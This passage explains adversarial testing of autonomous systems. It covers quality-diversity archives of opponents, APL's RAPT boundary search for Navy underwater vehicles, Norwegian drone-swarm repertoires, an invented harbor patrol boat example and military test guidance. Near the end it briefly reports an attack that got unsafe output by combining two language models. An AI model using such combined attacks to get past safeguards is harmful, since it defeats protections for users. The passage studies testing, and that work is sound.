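| Evaders | 91% → 92% | 0.13 → 0.12 | 49% → 55% | 0.56 → 0.76 | 3 → 3 |

The largest gain was in the cat's expertise, which rose from 0.47 to 0.81 with ranking. A cat scores below 0.5 if it fails to catch the mouse, so 0.47 means that at least one mouse escaped every cat in a typical set, though the closest cat had closed 94 percent of the distance it needed to. With ranking, every mouse in the tournament was caught by at least one cat in the typical set, and 0.81 corresponds to a catch within 1.9 seconds. The best single cat in such a set still caught only 57 percent of the mice, so someone defending against these cats would underestimate them by looking only at the best one.

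Expertise depends on the single hardest opponent, however, so part of the jump from 0.47 to 0.81 may come from a handful of the 4,000 mice that the cats faced. The Core War programs that Kumar and colleagues evolved one opponent at a time, for example, together lost to only 11 of the 294 human-written programs, but those 11 would have been enough to bring the set's expertise below 0.5. A tester would do well to report both the worst case and the share of opponents that the set can beat.

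GAME's original method, which groups opponents by video, did about as well as choosing them at random. Anne and colleagues conclude that a player's behavior in one match is a poor predictor of how it will do against other opponents. All four versions still used video descriptors to sort players within each opponent's archive, so the result does not show that the descriptors are useless.

Ranking covered less than the original method on the left side in Pong, and slightly less than random choice on both sides of the pursuers' contest. I would hesitate to count this against ranking, because coverage includes weak players, and the left-hand Pong players chosen by behavior had the higher coverage but the lower win rate.

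Robustness was zero for every method in Pong, because every player lost at least one match without winning a point. Expertise stayed at 0.5, because there was always some opponent against whom no player did better than a draw. With scores this coarse, neither measure distinguishes the methods. Anne and colleagues suggest that longer matches or a ball that speeds up faster might help.

They also checked whether ranking looked better only because it picked the final 50 players more carefully. They used ranking to pick the finalists from every method's last archives and reran the tournament. The cats' expertise was still 0.81 for the full ranking method and 0.47 for the original, so the benefit came from facing better-chosen opponents throughout the run.

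### Fifty elites, three answers

The last column is the most useful for a tester. The algorithm picked the 50 members of each set from up to 1,000 elites, but the median adversarial QD-score was never above 3. With the original method, a single pair of evaders typically escaped every pair of pursuers in the set. Anne and colleagues conclude that these contests do not have a wide variety of winning strategies.

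A firm with 50 intruders in its archive should therefore not report 50 separate threats. Some may be near copies, like the similar card decks that GAME stored for different opponents. Others may look different on video but fail against the same patrol.

The adversarial QD-score can also understate the number of threats. Suppose the firm sorts its intruders into kinds, where two intruders are of the same kind if they lose to exactly the same patrols. One patrol per kind is always enough to beat every intruder at least once, so the score can't exceed the number of kinds, but it may be much lower. For example, a robot that never left the door might stop both the sprinter and the creeper from the warehouse yard. The score would then be 1, but the original robot would still have two separate faults. To count the faults, the firm could repair one, replay the whole archive, and see which intruders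 still get in.

A low score also doesn't mean that the defender is safe. Patrols 1 and 2 are enough to beat all three intruders in the small table, but patrol 1 lets A in 90 percent of the time and patrol 2 lets B in 80 percent of the time, so the firm would need to know which intruder was coming to choose the right patrol. Patrol 2 also counts as beating C, who still gets in on 4 rollouts out of 10. If the firm counted an intruder as beaten only when it got in less than 10 percent of the time, no combination of these patrols would beat all three.

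### Who enters the tournament

All six measures depend on which methods enter the tournament. At a reviewer's suggestion, Anne and colleagues added a fifth method that combined ranking with the archive-free scoring of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues. With the new entrants, the median expertise of the pursuers from the ordinary ranking method fell from 0.58 to 0.50, and their adversarial QD-score fell from 1.5 to 1. In Pong, the right side's coverage fell from 49 to 42 percent.

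Adding an opponent can lower a set's robustness, expertise or adversarial QD-score but never raise them, so the published values are upper limits. The win rate can rise or fall, and whoever chooses the entrants can influence it. For example, if the firm enters two more copies of patrol 2, B wins three matches out of five and overtakes A and C, who win two each. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same weakness in Elo ratings, where a player's rating rises when someone adds copies of an opponent that the player beats.

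Adding copies of a player can also make Elo's predictions less accurate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example with three players, in which A beats C 90 percent of the time and B is closely matched with both. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 percent of the time.

Exact copies leave robustness, expertise and the adversarial QD-score unchanged, because these depend on the best or worst result, not how often it occurs. For averages, Balduzzi and colleagues propose weighting the opponents by a game-theoretic equilibrium, so that redundant copies make no difference. In the small table, the equilibrium weights are 36 percent for patrol 1, 43 percent for patrol 2 and 21 percent for patrol 3. With these weights, all three intruders average about 0.54, so B no longer looks worse than the others. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes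 another rating method that copies cannot distort.

Measures that resist copying are more affected by luck, since one freak match can decide them. When Anne and colleagues replayed a Parabellum tournament with a new random seed, match scores changed by 0.18 on average, but the Elo rankings stayed almost the same (correlations of about 0.96). A tester who reports robustness or expertise should replay the deciding matches several times.

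No formula can correct for opponents missing from the set. The 4,000 mice all came from versions of one algorithm and used the same small networks, so a cat that could catch all of them might still fail to catch a mouse programmed by a person. Kumar and colleagues had a better check in Core War because they had decades of human-written programs available as outside opponents. A firm with a single patrol robot has no such collection, but it could add older and patched versions of the software, along with patrols written by its own guards.

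## Choosing field tests for the US Navy's unmanned underwater vehicles

In November 2017, engineers from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) took an underwater vehicle to the Navy's test range at Keyport, Washington. They had 24 runs, compared with the 16 million simulated matches in each tournament in the previous section. They chose the runs with the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), software that APL had developed with funding from the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center.

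RAPT looks for varied test scenarios by searching for *performance boundaries*, places where a small change in the scenario changes what the vehicle does. For example, moving an obstacle slightly may turn a successful mission into a failed one, as Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*. RAPT is not MAP-Elites or any other QD algorithm, since it has no quality score to raise and no archive of elites.

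Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) argue in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* that live tests are too expensive to run when the result is already certain. Testing the vehicle's parts separately is not enough, because a vehicle can fail its mission even when every subsystem meets its requirements and reports no fault, particularly if it has to choose between conflicting objectives (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Gupta, 2017, *Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation*).

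### From simulations to pairs of scenarios

The fullest account of the method is Galen Mullins's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018). The search works as follows:

1. Engineers decide which features of the scenario can vary and how to score a run. A simple mission has two yes-or-no scores, one for reaching the goal and one for returning safely.
2. RAPT simulates a first batch of random scenarios.
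3. It fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of scenarios it has not yet run.
4. It proposes many new scenarios and simulates those where the prediction is uncertain and changes steeply. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the budget runs out.
5. It sorts the results into behavior modes. Two yes-or-no scores give four modes, from total success to total failure.
6. It matches scenarios with their nearest neighbors in other modes. If two are close enough, they form a boundary pair, and RAPT ranks the pairs by distance.

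The model in the earlier version is Gaussian process regression, which assumes that similar scenarios tend to have similar scores. For any scenario *x*, it gives a predicted score μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*) that grows with the distance from earlier runs. RAPT prefers scenarios with a high value of

$$I(x)=\lvert\nabla\mu(x)\rvert^{g}\,\sigma(x)^{v}$$

The first factor is the steepness of the prediction, and the engineers set the exponents *g* and *v*.

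Suppose only the starting battery charge varies, from 0 to 40 percent. A run scores 1 if the vehicle completes its mission and 0 if it turns back. The vehicle needs a 16 percent charge to complete the mission, but the engineers don't know this. They run simulations at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and the vehicle turns back in the first two and completes the rest.

Assume that the scores of two runs *d* percentage points apart have a correlation of *e*^(−*d*/10), and that before any runs the model expects a score of 0 with a variance of 1. Halfway between neighboring runs with different results, *h* points apart, the model then gives

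$$\lvert\mu'\rvert=\frac{1}{20\sinh(h/20)},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\tanh(h/20)}$$

Halfway between neighbors with the same result, the slope is zero. If the search considers only these midpoints and both exponents are 1, it proceeds like this:

| Gap between different results | Slope | Uncertainty | Product | Next run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 0.096 | 0.68 | 0.065 | 15% | turns back |
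| 15 to 20% | 0.198 | 0.49 | 0.098 | 17.5% | completes |
| 15 to 17.5% | 0.399 | 0.35 | 0.141 | 16.25% | completes |

After eight simulation runs, the engineers have a boundary pair at 15 and 16.25 percent. Covering the whole range at the same resolution would take 33 evenly spaced runs.

The product rises at each step, so the search would keep refining this boundary even if there were another one elsewhere. If *v* is raised to 3, the products become 0.030, 0.024 and 0.018, and a second boundary with a gap of ten points would take priority after the first step. Whatever the exponents, the search can miss a narrow range of failures between two successes. If the vehicle also failed between 23 and 27 percent, the runs at 20 and 30 percent would not reveal it. RAPT reduces this risk by starting with a larger batch and proposing scenarios at random instead of only at midpoints.

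The computing time for Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of runs. Mullins therefore developed a faster method that takes the nearest earlier runs and multiplies the variation in their scores by their distance. Another version stretches the parameters that affect the scores most, so that differences in unimportant ones have little effect.

Sorting the results is easy when all scores are yes or no. For continuous scores, such as remaining fuel, an algorithm called mean shift groups runs around the most common values, without engineers specifying the number of groups in advance. Another algorithm, DBSCAN, then separates scenarios that have the same outcome but lie in different regions of the test space, so collisions near the launch point and collisions near the goal can end up in separate groups.

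### How many simulations it takes

Mullins first tested the search on artificial functions with known boundaries. The table shows how many samples each method needed to cover 90 percent of the boundaries in two of these functions. The Sobol sequence spreads samples evenly, and LOLA-Voronoi is an existing method that also favors places where the output changes sharply.

| Method | Two parameters | Three parameters |
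|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 1,100 | 26,200 |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 960 | not given |
| Gaussian process | 600 | 21,300 |
| Nearest neighbors | 500 | 12,100 |

These totals are more reliable than the thesis's other comparison, the share of the boundary covered after a fixed number of samples. For three of the four methods, its figures for two different functions are nearly identical, which looks like a copying mistake. In the 2017 article, Mullins and colleagues also report that the Gaussian process search needed fewer than half as many samples as Latin hypercube sampling, another way of spreading samples evenly. They describe a simulated underwater mission whose six parameters set the positions of three obstacles, but give numerical results only for the artificial functions.

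Adding a single parameter multiplied the number of samples needed by more than 20, and a realistic mission has many more parameters. APL designed a mission with 18, with advice from test engineers at Keyport. The vehicle had to survey three areas in order, surface in a transmission area during a set time window, avoid obstacles and a no-go region, and return home before its battery ran out. The search varied the positions of most of these features, the timing, and the order of the surveys. APL gave the vehicle imperfect decision-making software to get a good mix of outcomes.

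Mullins submitted a million runs with a Sobol sequence, of which about 850,000 were valid, and another million with the nearest-neighbor search, of which about 883,000 were valid. The search found more of the rare outcomes. It collected about 20 percent fewer samples than the Sobol sequence on the most common boundary and at least 50 percent more on each of the others.

The search improved resolution only slightly, producing boundary pairs 4 to 8 percent closer together than those from the Sobol sequence. By Mullins's conversion, even a distance of 0.01 on the normalized scale could mean moving a barrier by 150 meters or the start time by 27 minutes. A million runs is very few for 18 parameters, because a grid of that size would have only about two values for each. The US Army Research Laboratory has proposed finding such transitions by stepping every parameter through its whole range, which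 is practical only when there are few parameters.

Some of the pairs were still informative. In one, the main difference was the length of the transmission window. With the longer window, the vehicle wasted fuel looking for a way around some barriers and failed its mission, but returned safely. With the shorter one, it left earlier to transmit and saved enough fuel to finish the surveys. It then got stuck between the barriers and the no-go region, and crossed that region to get home.

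### When the same scenario ends differently

These simulations were deterministic, but a real vehicle drifts, and its estimate of its position gets worse over time. To study this, Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios with five parameters and ran each one ten times. The vehicle could detect obstacles by sonar, but it had to rely on its position estimate to avoid the no-go areas. If its route passed close to a no-go area, the vehicle might enter the area in some runs and miss it in others, even though it had made the same decisions.

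On artificial functions, the nearest-neighbor search still beat the Sobol sequence when the boundaries were moderately blurred, but did no better once the blur was wide enough for all the modes to overlap. In the vehicle simulation, increasing the drift widened the boundaries until the whole test space counted as a boundary.

The yes-or-no scores were part of the problem. Mullins describes a scenario in which a strong tide left the vehicle undecided about whether it had enough fuel to continue. In about half the runs it returned safely, and in the others it hit an obstacle on the way back. RAPT was meant to find this kind of change in decision, but the mission score varied less than in scenarios where the vehicle merely drifted past its target. The distance to the survey area showed the change clearly.

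APL therefore arranged the scores in a tree. Mission success depends on waypoints, surveys and transmission, and each of these depends on measurements such as distance or time. RAPT first groups the runs by the scores at the top of the tree, then splits each group by the scores one level down. This let it find boundaries for all 66 measurements in about 20 seconds, compared with about two hours for the earlier method. When Mullins and colleagues used distances to the waypoint and the recovery point as scores, the boundaries stayed equally sharp as the drift increased. With yes-or-no scores, a program trained to tell the two sides of a boundary apart eventually did no better than chance as the drift grew.

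### Twenty-four runs in the water

The Keyport trials, held on November 14–17, 2017, used an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 meters long. APL reduced the mission to 13 parameters, dropping three small obstacles that had rarely affected the vehicle's behavior and adding the starting battery charge. It also shrank the area so that a run took less than half an hour. The solid obstacles were replaced with no-go zones, so the vehicle had nothing to hit, and a simulated sonar reported the zones' positions to it.

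RAPT generated 150,000 scenarios, of which about 123,000 ran successfully. The vehicle completed its mission in 93 percent of them but broke a safety rule in 57 percent. Most pairs on the safety boundary were of little interest, because the vehicle took almost the same route in both scenarios and entered a no-go zone in only one. So the engineers used the score tree to find pairs in which the vehicle made different decisions, and chose five.

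The engineers then simulated 2,000 slight variations of each of the ten chosen scenarios. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than they had appeared in the original data, and some were close to boundaries that nobody had noticed. For the third and fourth pairs, the engineers prepared alternative versions that were farther apart.

| Decision that the pair tested | Result in the water |
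|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle enters a no-go zone near the first waypoint | As simulated |
| Whether it gives up on a waypoint near a no-go zone | As simulated at the waypoint, but the later route differed |
| Whether it breaks off its surveys to transmit | Appeared after engineers changed the transmission windows |
| Whether it resumes its surveys after transmitting | Appeared after engineers reduced the starting charge, but the vehicle went home earlier than predicted |
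| Whether it has enough fuel to finish after transmitting first | As simulated, with one run of each scenario before bad weather stopped the tests |

Mullins attributes the differences to tide data that had almost no relation to the actual currents, and to the vehicle's speed. (The thesis describes the vehicle as faster than simulated in one passage and slower in others.) These errors shifted all the results in the same direction. In the battery example, if the real vehicle needed only a 14 percent charge, it would complete its mission at both 15 and 16.25 percent, and the pair would show no boundary. A closer pair of scenarios locates a boundary more precisely, but a simulation error is more likely to put both scenarios on the same side of it. Someone planning field tests should have wider pairs ready, as APL did.

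Mullins concludes that all the targeted behaviors appeared, and describes the study as the first to take tests from such a search into the field. The trials are good evidence that RAPT can find real changes in behavior, though two of the five pairs needed adjustment. The trials do not show that RAPT chooses better tests than an experienced engineer, because APL did not run hand-picked tests for comparison. The vehicle used APL's stand-in software, so the trials did not evaluate an operational Navy vehicle's software.

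### What became of RAPT

APL installed RAPT at Keyport, and Mullins expected the range to use it to design more tests. The thesis abstract describes it as "used at naval testing facilities" but names only Keyport. Stankiewicz, Mullins and Hawthorne also sought a patent on the method, titled *Determining Performance of Autonomy Decision-Making Engines*. A trade-magazine article from UST Media lists RAPT among the tools available and in use but does not name the vehicles it has tested.

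No public account seems to describe another field trial planned with RAPT, or any use of it in 2025 or 2026. Test ranges publish little about their work, so the Navy may not have abandoned it. Paul Stankiewicz, who worked on RAPT's search, went on to develop further testing strategies in a doctoral thesis, *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems* (2022). Johns Hopkins APL has also announced a tool that scores how well uncrewed surface vessels follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea.

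### Boundaries or worst cases

Boundary search suits a tester who needs to know where safe operation ends. For the warehouse firm, it might show that the patrol robot notices anyone moving faster than 0.4 meters per second. An archive of worst cases would contain the creeping intruder but might not show how much faster it could move before the robot noticed. Boundary pairs also help engineers find the cause of a failure, because the two scenarios differ only slightly. Mullins adds that scenarios near a boundary are the most sensitive to changes in the software, so they are useful for comparing versions. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) uses such pairs to improve the driving model as well as test it.

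An archive is the better choice when the tester wants to know how many ways the machine can fail and how badly. RAPT does not prioritize severe failures, and it has no boundary to find if the machine fails throughout the tested range. This would happen if the patrol robot never noticed anyone in dark clothing and the firm tested it only with intruders dressed that way. A QD search would still collect the different ways those intruders could get in.

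RAPT has the word "adversarial" in its name, but none of its published experiments included an opponent. The 2017 article's diagram of the system lists an adversary as something a simulation could contain, but the experiments varied only the surroundings, the timing, the order of tasks and the battery. APL could have added a patrol boat with a fixed route, described by a few numbers for its position and speed.

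An opponent that reacts to the vehicle would be harder to include. If a neural network controls the opponent, a scenario may need thousands of parameters. RAPT measures the distance between scenarios by their parameters, so two opponents that behave alike could count as far apart. A QD search is therefore better suited to finding different kinds of opponent.

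## Planning a military test around an archive of adversaries

Sondre Engebråten and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) have used MAP-Elites to fill an archive with varied behaviors for their own drones rather than an opponent's. They wanted a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate without central control, to do several conflicting jobs at once. Drones that keep moving explore an area well, while drones that hover at fixed distances make a steadier communication network. No single controller is best at both, so they evolved a large collection of controllers, which they call a repertoire, and let the operator choose among them.

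### Swarm behaviors for an operator

The first repertoire, in *Evolving a Repertoire of Controllers for a Multi-function Swarm* (Engebråten, Moen and colleagues, 2018), combined perimeter surveillance with a communication network. For *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebråten, Moen and colleagues, 2020), the team added a third job, locating a radio transmitter. They used one descriptor for each job:

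- **Exploration:** the median number of visits to each square of the area.
- **Network:** the area covered by the largest group of drones still in radio contact with each other.
- **Location:** how much the swarm's estimates of the transmitter's position vary.

They divided these into 10, 100 and 10 ranges, making 10,000 cells. Each drone responds to its six nearest neighbors, the least visited square next to it and the estimated position of the transmitter. The controller turns each into a pull or a push and adds them to get a velocity. The strength of each depends on distance, except for the least visited square, which gives only a direction. Only 29 numbers in a controller affect the swarm's behavior, so more than 8,000 controllers fit in a megabyte and a drone could carry the whole repertoire. The quality score favored controllers with weak forces, because gentle movement saves battery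 power.

Each run of the search simulated 40,000 controllers five times each. This took about 16 hours on 132 processor threads and filled an average of 2,031 cells, or about 20 percent of the archive. Some of the empty cells are probably impossible to fill, since a swarm that spreads out very widely to explore can't also stay within radio range. In further simulations, the swarm switched from one stored behavior to another partway through a mission and settled into the new one after briefly reorganizing.

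The team has also flown drones with controllers of this kind. In *Field-Testing of High-Level Decentralized Controllers for a Multi-Function Drone Swarm* (Engebråten, Glette and Yakimenko, 2018), four identical drones used hand-written controllers. *Towards a Multi-Function Swarm That Adapts to User Preferences* (Engebråten, Yakimenko and colleagues, 2018) reports trials of a few selected controllers on a small fleet of modified commercial drones. The flights showed that real drones responded too slowly for some of the simulated controllers and began to oscillate, so the researchers reduced the simulated drones' acceleration and the strength of their forces for the 2020 study. They tested the three-job repertoire only in simulation, although the University of Oslo's *REGENRAP* project page describes the wider project as demonstrating a viable real-world swarm.

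FFI has since developed other swarm software, and the Norwegian Army has received surveillance drones that run it. FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones* does not mention evolved repertoires, so the delivery is not evidence that the army uses them.

### Turning a repertoire into opponents

A tester couldn't simply use these controllers as adversaries. The search kept the gentlest controller in each cell, which is not necessarily the hardest to defend against. The simulation contained nothing to defend against, and the controllers have no input for a defender's position, so the swarm could not respond to a patrol.

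To reuse the method, a tester would have to put the system under test into the simulation, give the controllers a way to sense it, and replace the quality score with a measure of how badly that system performs. The descriptors would also have to change, because a defender has little interest in how well an intruding swarm maintains its network. The full search would then have to run again, though it could start from the old controllers instead of random ones. The old repertoire might be more useful unchanged, as varied but harmless traffic for checking false alarms.

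### A harbor patrol boat

The harbor example that follows is invented, including all its numbers. An unarmed patrol boat watches the entrance to a harbor and reports intruders to a control room. Under the written requirement, it must report any vessel that enters a marked zone without clearance within 60 seconds. The test team runs the boat's software in a simulated harbor, and the search controls three small intruding boats. The team chooses three descriptors, each with ten levels:

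- **Speed:** the intruders' average speed, from 0 to 30 knots.
- **Spacing:** the average distance between them, from 0 to 500 meters.
- **Resemblance to civilian traffic:** how closely their tracks match recorded tracks of ordinary harbor traffic.

The quality score is the share of four runs in which the patrol boat breaks the requirement. If two candidates tie, the archive keeps the one with the longer average reporting delay. This tiebreak is the search's only guidance while the boat catches every intruder, because it ranks an intruder reported after 50 seconds above one reported after 10.

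A boat that reported every vessel immediately would score perfectly against the archive but be useless, so the team also needs to set a limit on false alarms and run a separate test with harmless traffic. Some intruders may also be impossible to detect in time with the boat's sensors, so the team could show the same sensor pictures to a trained watchkeeper and set aside any scenario that the watchkeeper also fails.

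Three descriptors with ten levels each make 1,000 cells. If the team allows 100 candidates per cell and four runs per candidate, it needs 400,000 simulations. At one minute each on 100 processors, these take

$$\frac{1{,}000\times 100\times 4\times 1\ \text{minute}}{100}=4{,}000\ \text{minutes}\approx 67\ \text{hours}$$

The figure of 100 candidates per cell is an average. The search does not control which cell a candidate lands in, so some cells may receive thousands and others none. If the team added weather as a fourth descriptor with ten levels, keeping the same average would take about 28 days.

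One minute per simulation is a reasonable assumption for a simple simulator. The Norwegian search used about 38 seconds of processor time per simulation (2,112 processor hours for 200,000 simulations). A detailed battlefield simulation takes longer. *Are You REDy?*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, describes GhostPlay, a German armed forces project in which simulated opponents learn by playing against a simulated defense. One GhostPlay study ran about 1.8 million scenarios in three and a half weeks on a cluster of 200 computers, or nearly four computer-minutes per scenario. At that rate, the harbor search would take about 11 days on 100 computers.

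### Elites that were only lucky

With four runs per candidate, chance has a large influence on which intruders end up in the archive. Suppose that every candidate in one cell truly makes the patrol boat fail 20 percent of the time. The chance that a given candidate produces three or more failures in four runs is

$$4(0.2)^3(0.8)+(0.2)^4=0.0272$$

This is under 3 percent, but the cell receives 100 candidates. The chance that at least one of them does so is

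$$1-(1-0.0272)^{100}\approx 0.94$$

The cell's elite will therefore almost certainly appear to defeat the boat at least three-quarters of the time. If all 1,000 cells were like this one, the elites' average score would be about 0.77, nearly four times the true failure rate, and about 150 of the elites would have a perfect score. Even if the true rate were 5 percent, about three-quarters of the elites would have caused at least two failures in four runs.

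Luck can also keep genuine failures out of the archive. Suppose a cell holds a lucky elite with three failures out of four, and a new candidate truly defeats the boat 60 percent of the time. Unless the tie-break favors it, the candidate has to cause four failures out of four to replace the elite. The chance of that is only 13 percent, so the search will probably discard the more dangerous intruder.

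The team must therefore rerun every elite with fresh random seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's chance events, before reporting it, because the old seeds would reproduce the same lucky runs. Fifty fresh runs for each of 1,000 elites add 50,000 simulations, or about eight hours on the same processors. An elite with a true failure rate of 20 percent will then usually score between 9 and 31 percent, well below its original score of 75 percent.

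Picking the worst elites from these reruns again favors those that scored high partly by luck. If all 1,000 truly cause failure 20 percent of the time, the highest measured rate after 50 runs each will probably be close to 40 percent. The team should use the first reruns to choose a shortlist, rerun the shortlist with new seeds, and report only the results of that second set. For a shortlist of 50 elites with 200 runs each, this takes another 10,000 simulations, or less than two hours.

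The Norwegian repertoires show how much difference reruns can make. Engebråten and colleagues evolved three repertoires, using one, five and ten simulations per controller respectively. They then simulated every stored controller 100 more times and put it in the cell that matched its new average.

| Simulations per controller during the search | Cells filled at first | Cells filled after the reruns | Share remaining |
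|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 | 24% |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 | 37% |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 | 40% |

Chance affected the descriptors but not the quality score, which the researchers calculated directly from the controller's parameters. One unusual flight could put a controller in a hard-to-reach cell, even though its average behavior belonged in a cell that another controller already occupied. In the harbor, both the quality score and the descriptors could vary from run to run, so the team should recalculate an elite's cell along with its score.

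The three repertoires started at very different sizes but ended with nearly the same number of cells. This suggests that a tester could run each candidate only once or twice during the search and use the time saved for reruns. The evidence is limited because it comes from one repertoire of each kind and the quality score had no noise. With a noisy score, too few runs would also make the search discard more of the dangerous intruders. Engebråten and colleagues propose removing or retesting any solution that stays in the archive too long, which would give the discarded intruders another chance.

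### What the archive proves

An acquisition official has to decide whether to accept the boat, send it back or limit its use. The archive's strongest evidence for that decision is that particular failures exist. If an intruder defeats the boat in 120 of 200 fresh runs, the simulated boat clearly does not meet the 60-second requirement in that scenario. The team can show this without knowing how common the scenario is. The official should receive the scenario, the versions of the boat's software and the simulator, and the number of fresh runs and failures, so that someone else can repeat the result.

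The archive also works as a regression test, a set of old cases that engineers rerun after each software change to check that nothing got worse. The team should also keep intruders that the boat catches reliably, because an update might stop it from catching them. The official should withhold some scenarios from the manufacturer, which may otherwise tune the software to pass exactly the ones in the archive. Each major change would still require a new search.

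The third use is to choose field trials. Fifty elites may amount to only a few distinct threats, so the team should first group them by the repair that stops them. If the team has 24 runs on the water, as many as Johns Hopkins APL had for the trials it planned with RAPT, it can try eight scenarios three times each. Suppose an intruder defeats the simulated boat 75 percent of the time. If the simulation is right, the chance that the intruder fails in all three field runs is under 2 percent, so three failures would be good evidence that the simulation is wrong about that scenario. Two of the eight should be scenarios that the boat handles well in simulation, since defeats there would show that the simulator overestimates the boat's performance.

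An archive can't tell the official how often the boat will fail in service. That rate depends on what kinds of intruder actually come:

$$\text{failure rate}=\sum_c w_c\,\bar p_c$$

Here *w*_c is the share of real intrusions that fall in cell *c*, and *p̄*_c is the boat's average failure rate against them. The archive contains neither number, because it records the worst intruder found in each cell, not how common or typical that intruder is. Suppose 90 percent of intrusions fall in a cell where the boat misses 1 percent on average, and the other 10 percent fall in a cell where it misses 5 percent. The boat's overall failure rate is then 1.4 percent. The elites in those two cells might still defeat it 60 and 90 percent of the time, and an official who averaged those two rates would get 75 percent.

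To estimate a failure rate, the team would have to agree on a realistic mix of intrusions and sample from it at random, without searching for failures. If the boat caught every intruder in 300 random runs, the official could be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate for that mix was below 1 percent. This figure would be little use for predicting how the boat would do against someone who had watched it for a week and chosen a method accordingly, because that intruder does not come from the mix.

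The boat may also have faults that the archive does not reveal. The descriptors can miss an important difference between intruders, and a longer search might fill more cells or find more dangerous intruders in the cells already filled. Suppose 1 percent of the possible intruders in a cell always defeat the boat, and testing the others doesn't help the search find them. A hundred candidates would miss them all about 37 percent of the time. The cell would then score zero and look safer than most of its neighbors.

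### Current test guidance

US guidance for testing such systems is recent. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) sets policy and procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department then published two guidebooks on developmental testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and the *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), which covers autonomous systems, in September.

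The archive is more useful for developmental testing than for operational testing. Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers can still fix them, so a confirmed failure is useful even if it is rare. Operational testing is meant to show whether a system works for its intended users under realistic conditions. Scenarios that a search selected because the system failed in them don't represent those conditions, so testers can use the archive for ideas about what to include in an operational test, but not as a replacement for one.

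The department's developmental testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems and that methods and tools are still emerging. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not track its operational performance, and therefore recommends revising the measures as testing goes on (CNAS, 2025). Coverage and QD-score are such measures. A rise in QD-score from one search to the next may mean that the boat has got worse, that the search has improved, or that more of the elites scored well by chance.

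Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) give the best overview of allied practice in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. Established methods include dividing inputs into classes and testing a representative of each, concentrating tests near the edges between classes, and covering combinations of a few parameters at a time. An archive also divides scenarios into classes, but the search looks for the worst case in each class instead of assuming that one case can represent the rest. RAPT is closer to the second method because it looks for the edges.

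Richard and colleagues organize test evidence as an *assurance case*, which consists of claims about what the system must do, evidence about what it did, and an argument connecting them. Jin and Kapusta (2025) also propose a claims-based framework for US defense AI, meant to help field useful systems quickly without overlooking serious risks. In the harbor, a claim might be that the boat reports intruders in time. The reruns are evidence against that claim in particular scenarios. For the argument, testers would have to explain why the simulated boat and intruders resemble real ones, and the archive helps least with this part.

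### Eight assumptions behind a test

Richard and colleagues examined *agentic* systems, in which AI models pursue goals over many steps, use software tools, remember earlier work and may delegate tasks to other models. In June 2026, for example, the US defense department announced Agent Network, a system of such agents that would monitor intelligence and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions behind established test methods and argued that agentic systems weaken all of them. The table applies each assumption to the patrol boat.

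| Assumption | In the harbor test |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behavior into classes and sample each one | Two intruders in one cell may affect the boat very differently |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The search controls the intruders, but the boat decides where to point its camera |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | A new shore radar would change what the boat knows |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | This holds if the team resets the boat's memory before each run |
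| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | This fails if the boat keeps learning local traffic patterns in service |
| The objective stays fixed | The requirement doesn't change, but a boat that sets its own priorities might stop watching the entrance |
| Parts behave predictably when combined | A boat that passes alone might miss intruders when it shares the work with a second boat |
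| A person can supervise the system and step in | The simulations include no control-room staff |

Most of these assumptions are reasonable for a boat with fixed software and one narrow task, though such a boat would fall outside the paper's scope. They become weaker if the boat remembers earlier patrols or coordinates with other machines. Memory is a particular problem for the reruns, because the calculations above no longer apply if the boat learns from one simulated intruder before it meets the next. The team could reset the boat's memory before each run, but it would then be testing a boat that differs from the one in service.

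Testing two systems separately may also reveal little about how they work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two language models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. An archive search would have to run against the whole group of boats to find such failures.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave, but that it could support some narrower claims if the methods mature. One is that a system works within a declared set of conditions. They suggest borrowing from the testing of self-driving cars, where engineers define the roads, speeds and weather a car is built for, sample scenarios from that space, and report how much of it they covered. The harbor archive would do something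 similar for intruders moving at up to 30 knots and spaced up to 500 meters apart. Richard and colleagues warn that military conditions are harder to define, because they are contested and an adversary is trying to exploit them. Covering all 1,000 cells would give no assurance about an intruder outside the archive's speed and spacing limits.

Another narrower claim is about how much identical runs vary, which the team can measure from its reruns. The authors also propose judging how a system reaches its final output as well as the output itself. The patrol boat might send a report within 60 seconds only because it mistook a passing ferry for the intruder. This would meet the requirement as written, and only a replay would expose the error.

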